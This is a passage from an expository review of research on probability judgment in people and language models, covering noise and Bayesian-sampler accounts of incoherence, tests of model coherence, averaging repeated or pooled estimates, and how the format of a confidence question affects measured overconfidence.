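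| Pair of words | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Unlikely, likely | 95.7 | 85 |
| Improbable, probable | 91.3 | 84 |

Petridis and colleagues call these shortfalls subadditivity, but for events, psychologists call totals below 100 superadditive. The experiment doesn't test unpacking, because nobody described an event or listed its cases. The shortfalls also aren't necessarily errors. An even chance can fall between "likely" and "unlikely", so a person can consistently use "likely" for 70% and "unlikely" for 15%.

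### Unpacking and paraphrase

Even when an unpacked description covers the same event as the original, it mentions specific cases, such as hung juries or cirrhosis, that give the reader something new to think about. A paraphrase mentions no new cases because it only replaces words with others that mean the same.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives an example of a paraphrase that changed a model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, gave a 3% probability that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. In a separate chat, it gave 10% when the question was whether the death toll would "reach four figures". This is one of several examples picked to illustrate errors, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

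Support theory attaches support to descriptions, so it allows a question about "at least 1,000" deaths to have different support from one about deaths in "four figures". But neither reminding nor salience explains the difference, because "four figures" names no way for the deaths to happen. The corresponding test of unpacking would ask about 1,000 deaths "in a border clash, an exchange of missiles or some other direct conflict". If the model's probability rose from 3% to 10% after that question, the list might have led it to use relevant information that it did not use for the shorter question.

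## Can noisy sampling from coherent beliefs explain incoherent judgments?

People's probability judgments could break the rules of probability even if the memories behind them do not. In *Surprisingly Rational*, the cognitive scientist Fintan Costello and the mathematical physicist Paul Watts propose that people estimate probabilities sensibly, by counting remembered cases, but make random mistakes in the count. The main insight of this account, called "probability theory plus noise", is that random mistakes can push judgments in a predictable direction.

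### Misread memories

Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain on a random day by counting the rainy days they remember and dividing by all the days they remember. Each remembered day carries a mark for "rain" or "no rain", and the person misreads each mark with probability d. If P is the real share of rainy days in memory, the person correctly counts a share 1 − d of them, but also counts a share d of the dry days by mistake. The average estimate is therefore

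P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

With d = 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.3 gets an average estimate of 0.34. If the event has three equally likely parts, each part has a probability of 0.1 and gets an estimate of 0.18, so the three estimates add up to 0.54. This subadditivity appears because, when an event is rare, there are few cases to miss and many non-cases to count by mistake. With n parts, the sum exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d, which is 0.2 here.

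Likely events get estimates that are too low for the same reason. An event with a probability of 0.7 gets an estimate of 0.66 and its opposite gets 0.34, so the two still add up to 1, as the medical students' judgments of survival and death nearly did. But the account does not explain why a single question about "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" gets a higher estimate than one about a trial not ending in a guilty verdict, even though both questions cover the same remembered trials.

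Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In some versions of a 1983 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, more than 80% of participants ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". If a person remembers 100 cases, of which 10 have one feature and 8 have both, and d is 0.25, the average estimates are 30% for the one feature and 29% for both. Each estimate varies by about four points from one occasion to the next, so the estimate for both features will be higher about 40% of the time.

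In this version of the account, the fallacy can't occur more than half the time. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rates in the Linda experiment to misunderstandings, and cite experiments with clearer questions or bets in which the rate was 10% to 50%. They later allowed extra noise in judgments of combined events, which removes the limit.

### Errors that cancel

According to probability theory, any two events A and B satisfy

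P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Misreading multiplies each of the four probabilities by 1 − 2d and then adds d. Two of the resulting estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the d terms cancel. This leaves 1 − 2d times the original sum, which is still zero. The following example uses invented probabilities and d = 0.1.

| Weather | Underlying probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
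| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Wind | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rain and wind | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Rain or wind | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Wind but no rain | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The estimates in the identity give 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.18 − 0.66 = 0. The estimates for "rain" and "wind but no rain" should add up to the one for "rain or wind", but they exceed it by 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.66 = 0.10. This excess equals d because one error term does not cancel.

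Costello and Watts checked the identity with 83 people, who judged 12 pairs of weather events for a random day in Ireland. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sum that should be zero averaged 0.66, although 49% of the judgments of "and" events involved a conjunction fallacy. In a second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, the same sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should be zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts pooled the two sums and reported an average of −0.01, but that average is close to zero because the two deviations cancel. Extra noise for combined events could explain deviations of this size.

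The second experiment also included four sums with one error term left over, which averaged about 25, and two sums with two left over, which averaged about 51. These results imply that d is about 0.25. The doubling adds little confirmation, because each sum with two error terms left over is arithmetically equal to two of the sums with one added together.

Someone who answered 25 to every question would also produce averages of 0, 25 and 50. People don't do this, but it means we can't use the identities alone to distinguish coherent beliefs sampled with noise from answers that hardly depend on the question. The identities are persuasive only with evidence that people's answers track the events.

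At least one rule of thumb can produce this cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that people using rules of thumb could do so only by in effect following probability theory. In a rival model by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues, people judge "A and B" by averaging the two separate probabilities with more weight on the lower one, and "A or B" by averaging them with more weight on the higher one. If the weights are 70% and 30% in both cases, rain at 0.3 and wind at 0.5 give 0.36 for "and" and 0.44 for "or". These add up to 0.8, as the two separate probabilities do, so the identity holds exactly. A better argument against averaging is that it implies a conjunction fallacy at least half the time, while for some pairs of events people commit it reliably less often.

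### Mental samples and a prior

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same averages without any misremembering. In their example, someone at a village fair estimates their chance of knocking a coconut off its stand by recalling or imagining a few throws and counting the successes. If they imagine one throw and it succeeds, the proportion of successes is 100%, which is far too confident.

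A sensible person would combine the count with a prior, meaning what they believed about the probability before counting. Zhu and colleagues use a symmetric prior, which favours neither success nor failure and works like adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. With S successes in N samples, the estimate is

(S + b) / (N + 2b).

With b = 1, the single successful throw gives 2/3. Since S averages N times the underlying probability P, the average estimate is

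N/(N + 2b) · P + b/(N + 2b).

This is the same as Costello and Watts's formula if d = b/(N + 2b). For example, eight samples with b = 1 give d = 0.1, so an event with a probability of 0.3 again gets 0.34, and each of its three parts, with a probability of 0.1, gets 0.18. The average subadditivity and the average errors in the identities are therefore the same in both accounts.

In one account the pull towards 50% is a fault of memory, and in the other it is a reasonable correction for a small sample. For an event with a probability of 0.3, the typical error of an estimate from eight samples is about 16 percentage points without the prior and 14 with it. But the prior makes estimates less coherent, because the estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole. It also makes estimates of very rare events worse, raising the typical error from 5 points to 10 if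 the probability is 0.02. Zhu and colleagues argue that people still gain overall as long as most probabilities they judge aren't that extreme, and that coherence matters less to someone who draws new samples for every question and could not be fully coherent anyway.

### Icy and frosty

The two accounts differ on conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a frosty day is also icy. Suppose that 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 8% are both, so the true answer is 80%. In Costello and Watts's account, a person counts how many of the days marked as frosty are also marked as icy, but can misread either mark. With d = 0.1, half of the days the person reads as frosty are not frosty, and the estimate is about 43%. In the Bayesian sampler, the person imagines only frosty days and adjusts the count as usual, which gives 74%.

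Zhu and colleagues had 59 students judge the probabilities of two pairs of weather descriptions that go together, the rare "icy" and "frosty" and the common "normal" and "typical." Probability theory plus noise predicts that four identities involving conditional probabilities will average zero for both pairs. The Bayesian sampler predicts positive values for the rare pair and negative values for the common one. Seven of the eight results differed reliably from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicted. When the researchers fitted the models to each person's average answers, the Bayesian sampler did best for 40 of the 59 people and probability theory plus noise for 18.

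When 84 other students judged weather events that were less closely related, the identities could not distinguish between the accounts, though the Bayesian sampler fitted average answers best for 52 of the students. The sampler fitted individual answers better when the researchers assumed that people drew few samples, but not when they allowed for larger samples.

Even the clear results are about how people handle conditional probabilities, not why their estimates move towards 50%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that if people sampled only frosty days but misread some of them, the probability theory plus noise model would give the same averages as the Bayesian sampler.

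A larger dataset is hard for both accounts to explain. Before the 2020 American election, 1,451 people judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in various states, and a sampling model based on quantum probability predicted their answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 of these people. For any two states there are four possible results, such as Trump winning both, and their probabilities should add up to 100%. People's totals were off by 125 percentage points on average. In both accounts, the average total cannot exceed 200%, because even if noise or the prior completely overrides the evidence, each of the four judgments would average 50%. Random variation around that limit could explain part of the gap, but something else probably also raised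 people's answers.

### Samples that depend on one another

People's thoughts don't come to mind independently. When psychologists ask people to name animals, neighbouring answers tend to be related, so "lion" is more likely to come after "tiger" than after "goldfish". Later versions of the Bayesian sampler therefore let each sample depend on the one before. This dependence makes the samples less informative. If each sample correlates with the next at 0.5, 24 samples carry only about as much information as eight independent ones, so a sensible person should rely more on the prior.

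Where the sampling starts also matters. Someone who hears "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" may begin with tax lawyers and move on to similar cases. If the listed examples are common, starting there helps the person find many cases, and the estimate rises. If they are rare, the person spends time on cases that are hard to find, and the estimate falls. This could explain why a list sometimes raises a judgment and sometimes lowers it, which neither simple account can explain. A similar process could produce question-order effects if people reuse part of an earlier sample or start from where it ended.

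*The samplr package* describes software for simulating such processes and applies them to choices, response times and confidence as well as probability judgments. The wider scope is attractive, but a researcher who can choose the starting point, correlation, sample size and prior has more ways to fit the data after the fact.

### A probability that nobody reports

Both accounts allow people to have coherent underlying probabilities that differ from everything they say. Someone who draws two samples and has a prior with b = 1 can only answer 25%, 50% or 75%. If the underlying probability is 30%, no answer will ever equal it. The average answer will be 40%, and asking more often won't bring it closer to 30%. But a researcher who knew that d was 0.25 could work backwards:

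(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

This possibility matters to philosophers who, like Herrmann and Levinstein, think that having beliefs requires some coherence. People's underlying probabilities could meet that requirement even though their answers do not.

It is less clear whether such a probability is a credence in the mentalists' sense, which is a state that helps to cause behaviour. If a person draws new samples for each decision, the underlying probability affects what they do only through those samples, much as the mix of balls in an urn affects which ones are drawn. Someone might count that as a kind of causing, or might say that the person has a new credence for each decision.

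A more basic objection is that nobody has observed the underlying probabilities. Zhu and colleagues estimated them from the same answers that the probabilities were meant to explain. They fitted three numbers for each pair of events and derived the rest from the rules of probability, which guaranteed that the underlying probabilities would be coherent. The fit is still some evidence, because those three numbers and a few others had to account for 20 different judgments. It shows that a coherent source could have produced the answers, but an incoherent source might fit as well or better, as the quantum model did for the election.

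Researchers can avoid some of this freedom by asking about games of chance, where they can calculate the probabilities. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* assumes that people's mental samples follow the true probabilities. Its participants overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. This is evidence of a pull towards 50%, but many theories that don't assume coherent beliefs also predict one.

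The Bayesian sampler isn't fully coherent, either. With b = 1, the person starts out treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Nobody can consistently think this about "rain and wind", "rain without wind" and "rain", because the third probability is the sum of the first two. Zhu and colleagues point this out themselves. A consistent prior exists, but it would make people's answers coherent on average, and their average answers are incoherent.

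### The first tests on language models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied the tests used on people to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, all long since overtaken by newer models. The models gave probabilities for 24 pairs of events in 2025, half about English weather and half about politics. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight identities that should all equal zero.

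The models' errors were in the same direction as people's. The two identities with equal numbers of plus and minus signs were closest to zero. The four with one extra plus sign were above zero, and the two with two extra plus signs were higher still. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

The models also resembled people in how much their answers varied. When Zhu and Griffiths asked the models the same question five times, answers near 50% varied more than answers near 0% or 100%, so a graph of variance against the average answer was shaped like an upside-down U. The Bayesian sampler implies this shape. With eight samples and b = 1, the standard deviation of the estimates is about 14 percentage points for an underlying probability of 0.5 but only 6 for one of 0.05. But the shape is weak evidence for any particular process, because answers near the end of a scale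 have little room to vary.

Zhu and Griffiths suggested that the resemblance comes from training models to predict the next token. Under certain assumptions, this prediction amounts to averaging over the possible underlying probabilities of an event, weighted by how well each fits the prompt. The Bayesian sampler does something similar. One assumption is that token order makes no difference, which they admit may not strictly hold. They also took the similarity between the four models as a strong sign that the pattern is inherent in models trained this way.

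### More coherent models

GPT-5 did not show the human pattern. Imannezhad and colleagues asked it the same 78 questions about the 2020 election that 553 people had answered. For each person, they told the model to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state, and let it see its last seven answers.

| Measure | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments with a conjunction fallacy | 18.8% | 58.5% |
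| "Or" judgments below one of the two separate events | 18.7% | 57.5% |
| Average error in the total for Biden and Trump winning a state | below 0.01 points | 24.8 points |
| Average error in the total for the four results in two states | 0.1 points | 125 points |

Double conjunction fallacies, in which the combination gets a higher probability than either event alone, made up 37% of people's conjunction fallacies but only 0.5% of GPT-5's. The model gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply reciting the election results. But it could see its recent answers, and the questions about single states came first and together. It may have kept the totals at 100% by subtracting one answer from 100 to get the other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* rightly treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate chats.

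Imannezhad and colleagues also found that the sizes of GPT-5's "and" and "or" errors correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.03 in people. They suggest that one mechanism causes both errors, perhaps one that resembles an early quantum model of judgment, though they warn that the low error rates could have inflated the correlation. There is a simpler possibility. Rearranging Costello and Watts's identity gives

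P(A and B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A or B).

If a model's answers satisfy this identity and it rates "A and B" as more probable than A, it must also rate "A or B" as less probable than B, by the same amount. The two errors would then rise and fall together, whatever caused them.

A stricter test asks each question in a separate conversation. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability,

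P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z),

where the sum runs over all the possibilities z. In one example, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from a newspaper's past reports whether the paper is careful or careless. Given the evidence, the paper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability should be

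0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the one implied by its answers about the parts. The two answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was several times larger for some other models, mostly on problems that described the evidence in words like "usually" or required several claims to be true at once.

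Asking some questions in three wordings helped separate instability from lasting incoherence. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the problem. On particular problems, however, Gemini's gaps stayed away from zero under all three wordings. They also tended to run opposite to those of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Potash concludes that such errors probably come from each model's own training rather than from a shared rule of thumb.

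*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) also examines whether models' probabilistic beliefs are consistent with one another. It concludes that the models are not consistently Bayesian, so good results on some tests don't establish that a model is coherent in general.

### Similar errors and different causes

Models and people could make identical average errors while forming their estimates in different ways. In people, misread memories and a cautious prior lead to the same averages, so telling them apart takes further evidence. A model could also reproduce the pattern without drawing any samples of events, because it learns from text written by people, whose estimates may already lean towards 50%.

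Randomness also enters at a different point in a model than in Costello and Watts's account, where mistakes happen before the person arrives at a number and shift the average answer. When a model answers immediately, chance enters only after the model has computed the probabilities of the possible answers. Sampling from those probabilities at a temperature of 1 adds scatter but no bias, so any pull towards 50% must come from the computation itself. This fits the modest gain that Andrews and Sarkar got from averaging stock forecasts.

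The comparison is closer for models that reason in writing before they answer, because each token drawn can affect the rest of the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully during such reasoning. But if reasoning were like collecting mental samples, more of it should make answers more coherent. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, longer reasoning made no detectable difference in any of the seven models. The two most coherent models also reasoned the least, using 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

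Researchers can look for coherent probabilities inside a model, which they can't yet do with a person. Dies and colleagues decoded probabilities from models' internal states and checked four inequalities that coherent probabilities for a pair of statements must satisfy. For every model and subject, at most 0.206% of pairs satisfied all four. This result gives no evidence of a hidden coherent source, but the test allowed almost no margin for error, so a slightly inaccurate decoder could make coherent probabilities fail it.

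## How much is gained by averaging one person's repeated estimates?

When the true value of a quantity is known, a researcher can check whether the average of one person's guesses is closer to it than a single guess. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess to each question, which 255 people gave immediately and 173 gave three weeks later.

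Several estimates of one quantity by the same person are called an inner crowd. Vul and Pashler reported that the average of two guesses had about 6.5% less squared error than the first guess when the second came immediately, and 16% less when it came three weeks later.

In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) publicly registered their plan and then repeated the experiment with students in Leuven. They also recalculated the original results from the raw data and found slightly larger gains of 8% and 18%. The table shows the average squared errors.

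| Experiment | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediately (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, after three weeks (173) | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, immediately (471) | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, after three weeks (140) | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Averaging helped in the replication too, by 8% when people guessed again immediately and 10% when they waited three weeks. But the extra benefit of waiting almost disappeared. The second guesses were worse than the first, so people probably hadn't looked up the answers in between.

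The distance between the two guesses helps explain the result for waiting, because the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus the square of half that distance. In the replication, this implies that the guesses were typically about 16 percentage points apart when people guessed again immediately and 19 points apart after three weeks. Averaging could therefore cancel more error after the wait, but the later guesses were also less accurate compared with the first ones. The comparison isn't a clean test of waiting, because the immediate group took part in a laboratory and the three-week group, who were older on average, took part online.

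Instructions can also make second guesses more useful. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had 101 students in Basel date 40 historical events. Half had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think about why, and guess again from that new perspective. The others just guessed twice. According to the British Psychological Society, averaging made the first group's estimates 4.1% more accurate and the second group's only 0.3% more accurate. Averaging helped 72% of the people who had the instruction. These percentages use a different measure from Vul and Pashler's, so we can't compare them directly. The instruction may also work partly by discouraging people from repeating the same date, since averaging two identical guesses changes nothing.

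### Why the gain runs out

Suppose that every guess equals the truth plus a bias B that everyone shares, plus an error that averages zero and has variance v. If the errors in any two guesses by the same person have a correlation of r, the average of k guesses has a variance of

(1/k²)[kv + k(k − 1)rv] = v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

The first term in the brackets comes from the k separate errors and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different errors. Averaging leaves B unchanged, so the expected squared error is

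B² + v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

As k grows, this falls towards B² + rv but never below it. The rv term remains because a person repeats some mistakes in every estimate, such as relying on a remembered figure that is too high.

If one person's guesses have a bias of 10 percentage points, a variance of 400 and a correlation of 0.8 with each other, a single guess has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. The average of two guesses has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 × 1.8/2 = 460, which is 8% less. The table compares this person with a group of people who share the same bias but whose errors are otherwise uncorrelated (r = 0).

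| Number of guesses | All from one person | Each from a different person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 460 | 300 |
| 5 | 436 | 180 |
| 100 | 421 | 104 |
| Unlimited | 420 | 100 |

Under these assumptions, the average of an unlimited number of guesses by one person is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1/r people, or 1.25 people when r is 0.8. If waiting between guesses reduced r to 0.5, one person's average could at most match the average of two people.

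*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found a similar limit outside the laboratory, in 1.2 million guesses from three competitions with prizes. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and it helped more when the person waited between guesses. But averaging many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people. In the formula, this implies a correlation slightly below 0.5.

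### Five guesses in a row

The limit seems to be lower when people make all their guesses in one sitting. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, asked 144 people in Zurich for five successive guesses to questions about Switzerland, and paid them for the accuracy of each one. Averaging two guesses from one person improved accuracy as much, on average, as averaging one guess each from 1.1 people. They extrapolated from all five guesses and estimated that even an unlimited number from one person would be equivalent to only 1.28 people.

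The researchers averaged the logarithms of the guesses because a few huge guesses can ruin an ordinary average. When people estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the ordinary average of their answers was 6,046, while the average based on logarithms was 175.

The benefit also depended heavily on the question. For population density, averaging endless guesses from one person would have been as accurate as averaging one guess each from 2.7 people. For two other questions, extra guesses hardly helped, and for the number of rapes registered in 2006, the error of the average rose as people added guesses. The formula cannot produce this rise, because the error it gives falls with every extra guess unless r is 1. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people sometimes convince themselves that their first guess was right, or make wilder guesses as they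 go on. Each question had only 48 respondents, so the result for a single question is less certain than the overall limit.

### Is there a probability distribution in the mind?

Vul and Pashler took the benefit of averaging as evidence that people hold a probability distribution over possible answers and that each guess is a sample from it. Sampling theories of probability judgment make a similar assumption.

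Their results do count against the simple alternative that people gave their single best answer first and then, because the researchers wanted a different number, moved a random distance away from it. If that were so, the average would equal the first guess plus half of the random step, and would be less accurate than the first guess. In all four groups the average was more accurate, so the second guess must have added something useful.

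But a second guess can add useful information even if the person has no stored sense of how probable each answer is. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) suggest that waiting helps because people forget their first guess and the knowledge they used to reach it. Someone might first estimate America's share of the world's airports from the size of the country, and later from the number of other countries. The two estimates would contain partly different errors, so averaging them would help. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account of opinions, in which people answer from whichever considerations they happen to recall.

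The formula applies to both explanations because it requires only that the errors differ. The falling accuracy on some questions is harder to explain with independent samples from a fixed distribution, but each sample could still depend on earlier ones.

### Asking one model many times

Researchers can ask a language model the same question in many separate conversations, so no answer influences the next. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, compared this with the inner crowd. They gave ten models, all now old, problems such as estimating how many marbles fill a measuring cup, and drew 30 answers from each model at a temperature of 1. For every model, the median of the 30 was more accurate than its single answer at a temperature of zero.

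The gain was large for models that sometimes gave absurd answers, but small for GPT-4, whose average error fell only from 104% to 100% of the true value. Taking the mean instead of the median often made the estimates far less accurate, for the same reason as in the Swiss population example.

Newer models also gained from averaging, though not on every problem. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight estimation questions 30 times each. Averaging reduced GPT-5's error from 20% to 9% on the number of units of blood donated each day, but left Claude's error at 22.6% on a share price to be predicted from earlier prices. All 30 of Claude's answers to that question must have been too low, since otherwise some errors would have cancelled.

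Separate runs of a model are independent in that one does not affect another, but they share the same weights and prompt. As runs are added, their average approaches the model's mean answer to that prompt, so more runs cannot remove any error in that mean.

### Combining different models

Averaging may cancel more error when the answers come from different models, because the models may make different mistakes. Brenne and Meske also pooled ten answers from each of their three models. The pooled average was the most accurate on three of the eight problems. On the other five, a single model's average was better, but it wasn't always the same model. Someone who didn't know which model to trust would usually have done better with the pool, because its error was below the mean error of the three single-model averages on seven of the eight problems.

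Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts from five models, with at most three from each, on 113 questions about future events. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models.

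This experiment is weaker evidence about repeated sampling than it seems. The researchers had already averaged three runs of each model, so a second "forecast" from a model only gave that average more weight. They also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. The benefit of discussion also seems to depend on variety among the models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

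Using different models doesn't guarantee an accurate average, however. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from a prediction market, without letting them search the web. For 94 of the questions, the answer became known only after all the models' training data ended. Douven scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The simple average of the 15 models scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would score.

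The models evidently shared errors that averaging could not remove. The best combination, a formula that learned from earlier questions how to weight the models, scored 0.241, only slightly better than always answering 50%. It gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's accuracy hardly affected its weight. Unlike an ordinary average, it gave nine models negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

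### Five estimates in one reply

Asking a model for several estimates at once would be cheaper. Jhang tested this approach in November 2026 in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The prompts asked for either one estimate or five, with each of the five weighted by how likely the model rated it. The weights had to add up to 1, and software calculated the weighted average.

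One prompt described Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a local birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, so averaging five estimates gave almost the same answer as asking for one.

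The main study covered five kinds of judgment in six setups: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort. Of the 45 tests Jhang specified in advance, 11 found a reliable effect. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important, and it was an increase in error. GPT-OSS-120B had read that an event happened, so it should have given the event a probability of nearly 100%. Its answers fell short of 100% by about 11 percentage points more when it gave five estimates than when it gave one. This may be because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any variation among the five lowers their average. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by about 4 points.

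On problems that combined a base rate with the accuracy of a test, asking for five estimates raised the error of Claude and Qwen by a point or less and slightly reduced that of GPT-6.1 Sol. Asking for five estimates also made Qwen much less susceptible to an irrelevant number in the prompt, but made GPT-OSS-120B more susceptible. Jhang treated these comparisons as descriptive rather than as formal tests.

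A follow-up with four open or smaller models tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights. It used base-rate problems and problems that stated the same facts as either success rates or failure rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and its last row shows the difference between answers to the success and failure wordings.

| Measure | One estimate | Worked arithmetic | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
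|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on success-or-failure problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Difference between wordings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates made base-rate answers worse but success-or-failure answers better. When the request also asked for weights, the improvement came largely from one model, Gemma 4. Asking for weights increased all three measures. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so the harm came from how the request changed the models' estimates, not from how the software combined them. Working through the arithmetic gave the best results on every measure.

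When a model gives five numbers in one reply, it generates each one with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent guesses. Once GPT-6.1 Sol had written 0.5% and 1%, those numbers could influence the rest. The prompt also asked it to weight alternatives, which encourages a spread of values around one judgment rather than fresh attempts at the question. Separate runs avoid this dependence between answers, and Vul and Pashler used a delay to try to reduce it in people.

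### A more accurate number that nobody believed

Averaging can improve accuracy without producing a number that anyone believed. The average of forecasts from Grok and GPT-5 may be more accurate than either one, although neither model gave that number. The same can be true of two guesses by one person.

Suppose someone knows a treaty was signed at the end of a world war but can't remember which war. They consider 1919 and 1945 equally likely, and guess one year on Monday and the other on Friday. Each guess has an expected squared error of half of 26², or 338. The average of the two guesses, 1932, is certain to be 13 years out, so its squared error is 169. The average is the better estimate by this measure, even though the person is sure the treaty wasn't signed in 1932.

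## Is a person overconfident, or does it depend on how confidence is asked for?

A guess at the date of a treaty can be 13 years out. A single confidence judgment is harder to score, because someone who is 70% sure of an answer will simply turn out to be right or wrong. Researchers therefore collect many judgments and compare them with how often people were right. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, about 90% of those they give with 90% confidence, and so on. The usual measure of overconfidence is

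mean confidence − share of answers that are right.

Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The same people can look well calibrated when a researcher asks for their confidence in one format and badly calibrated in another. Suppose the researcher wants to find out how well someone knows the sizes of German cities. One way is to ask whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants, and how sure the person is of the answer. Another is to ask for a 90% interval, a low and a high figure that the person is 90% sure Heidelberg's population lies between. A third is to ask 50 questions about pairs of cities and then ask how many the person thinks they got right.

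### Single answers and total scores

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students in Konstanz two sets of two-choice questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other had 300 questions about which of two West German cities was larger, covering every pair in a random sample of 25 large cities. The students rated their confidence from 50% to 100% after each answer. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

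| Average per 50 questions | General knowledge | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Number right, according to confidence in single answers | 33 | 35 |
| Number right, according to the students' own estimates | 25 | 27 |
| Number actually right | 26 | 36 |

On the general-knowledge questions, the students' confidence in single answers exceeded their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but their estimates of their scores were almost exact. On the city questions, their confidence in single answers matched their accuracy, but they underestimated their scores by about nine points.

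The first row of the table uses a rule of probability. If a person gives answer i a probability pᵢ of being right, the number of right answers they should expect is

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₅₀,

whether or not the answers are related. The students' estimates were about eight or nine lower than this sum on both sets. So the two formats disagreed by nearly the same amount each time, and the choice of questions determined which one looked accurate.

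Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the disagreement by what people consider in each case. People judge a single answer using cues. For example, a city with a team in the top football league was larger than one without in 91% of pairs, so someone who knows only which city has a team should be 91% confident that it is larger. To estimate how many answers they got right, people think of how they usually do in quizzes. Cues fail more often in quizzes than in random pairs because quiz writers like misleading questions, such as whether Rome is further north than New York (it is).

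When the researchers picked 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence returned. This supports their explanation less than it seems, because choosing questions that many people got wrong tends to produce overconfidence whatever caused the mistakes.

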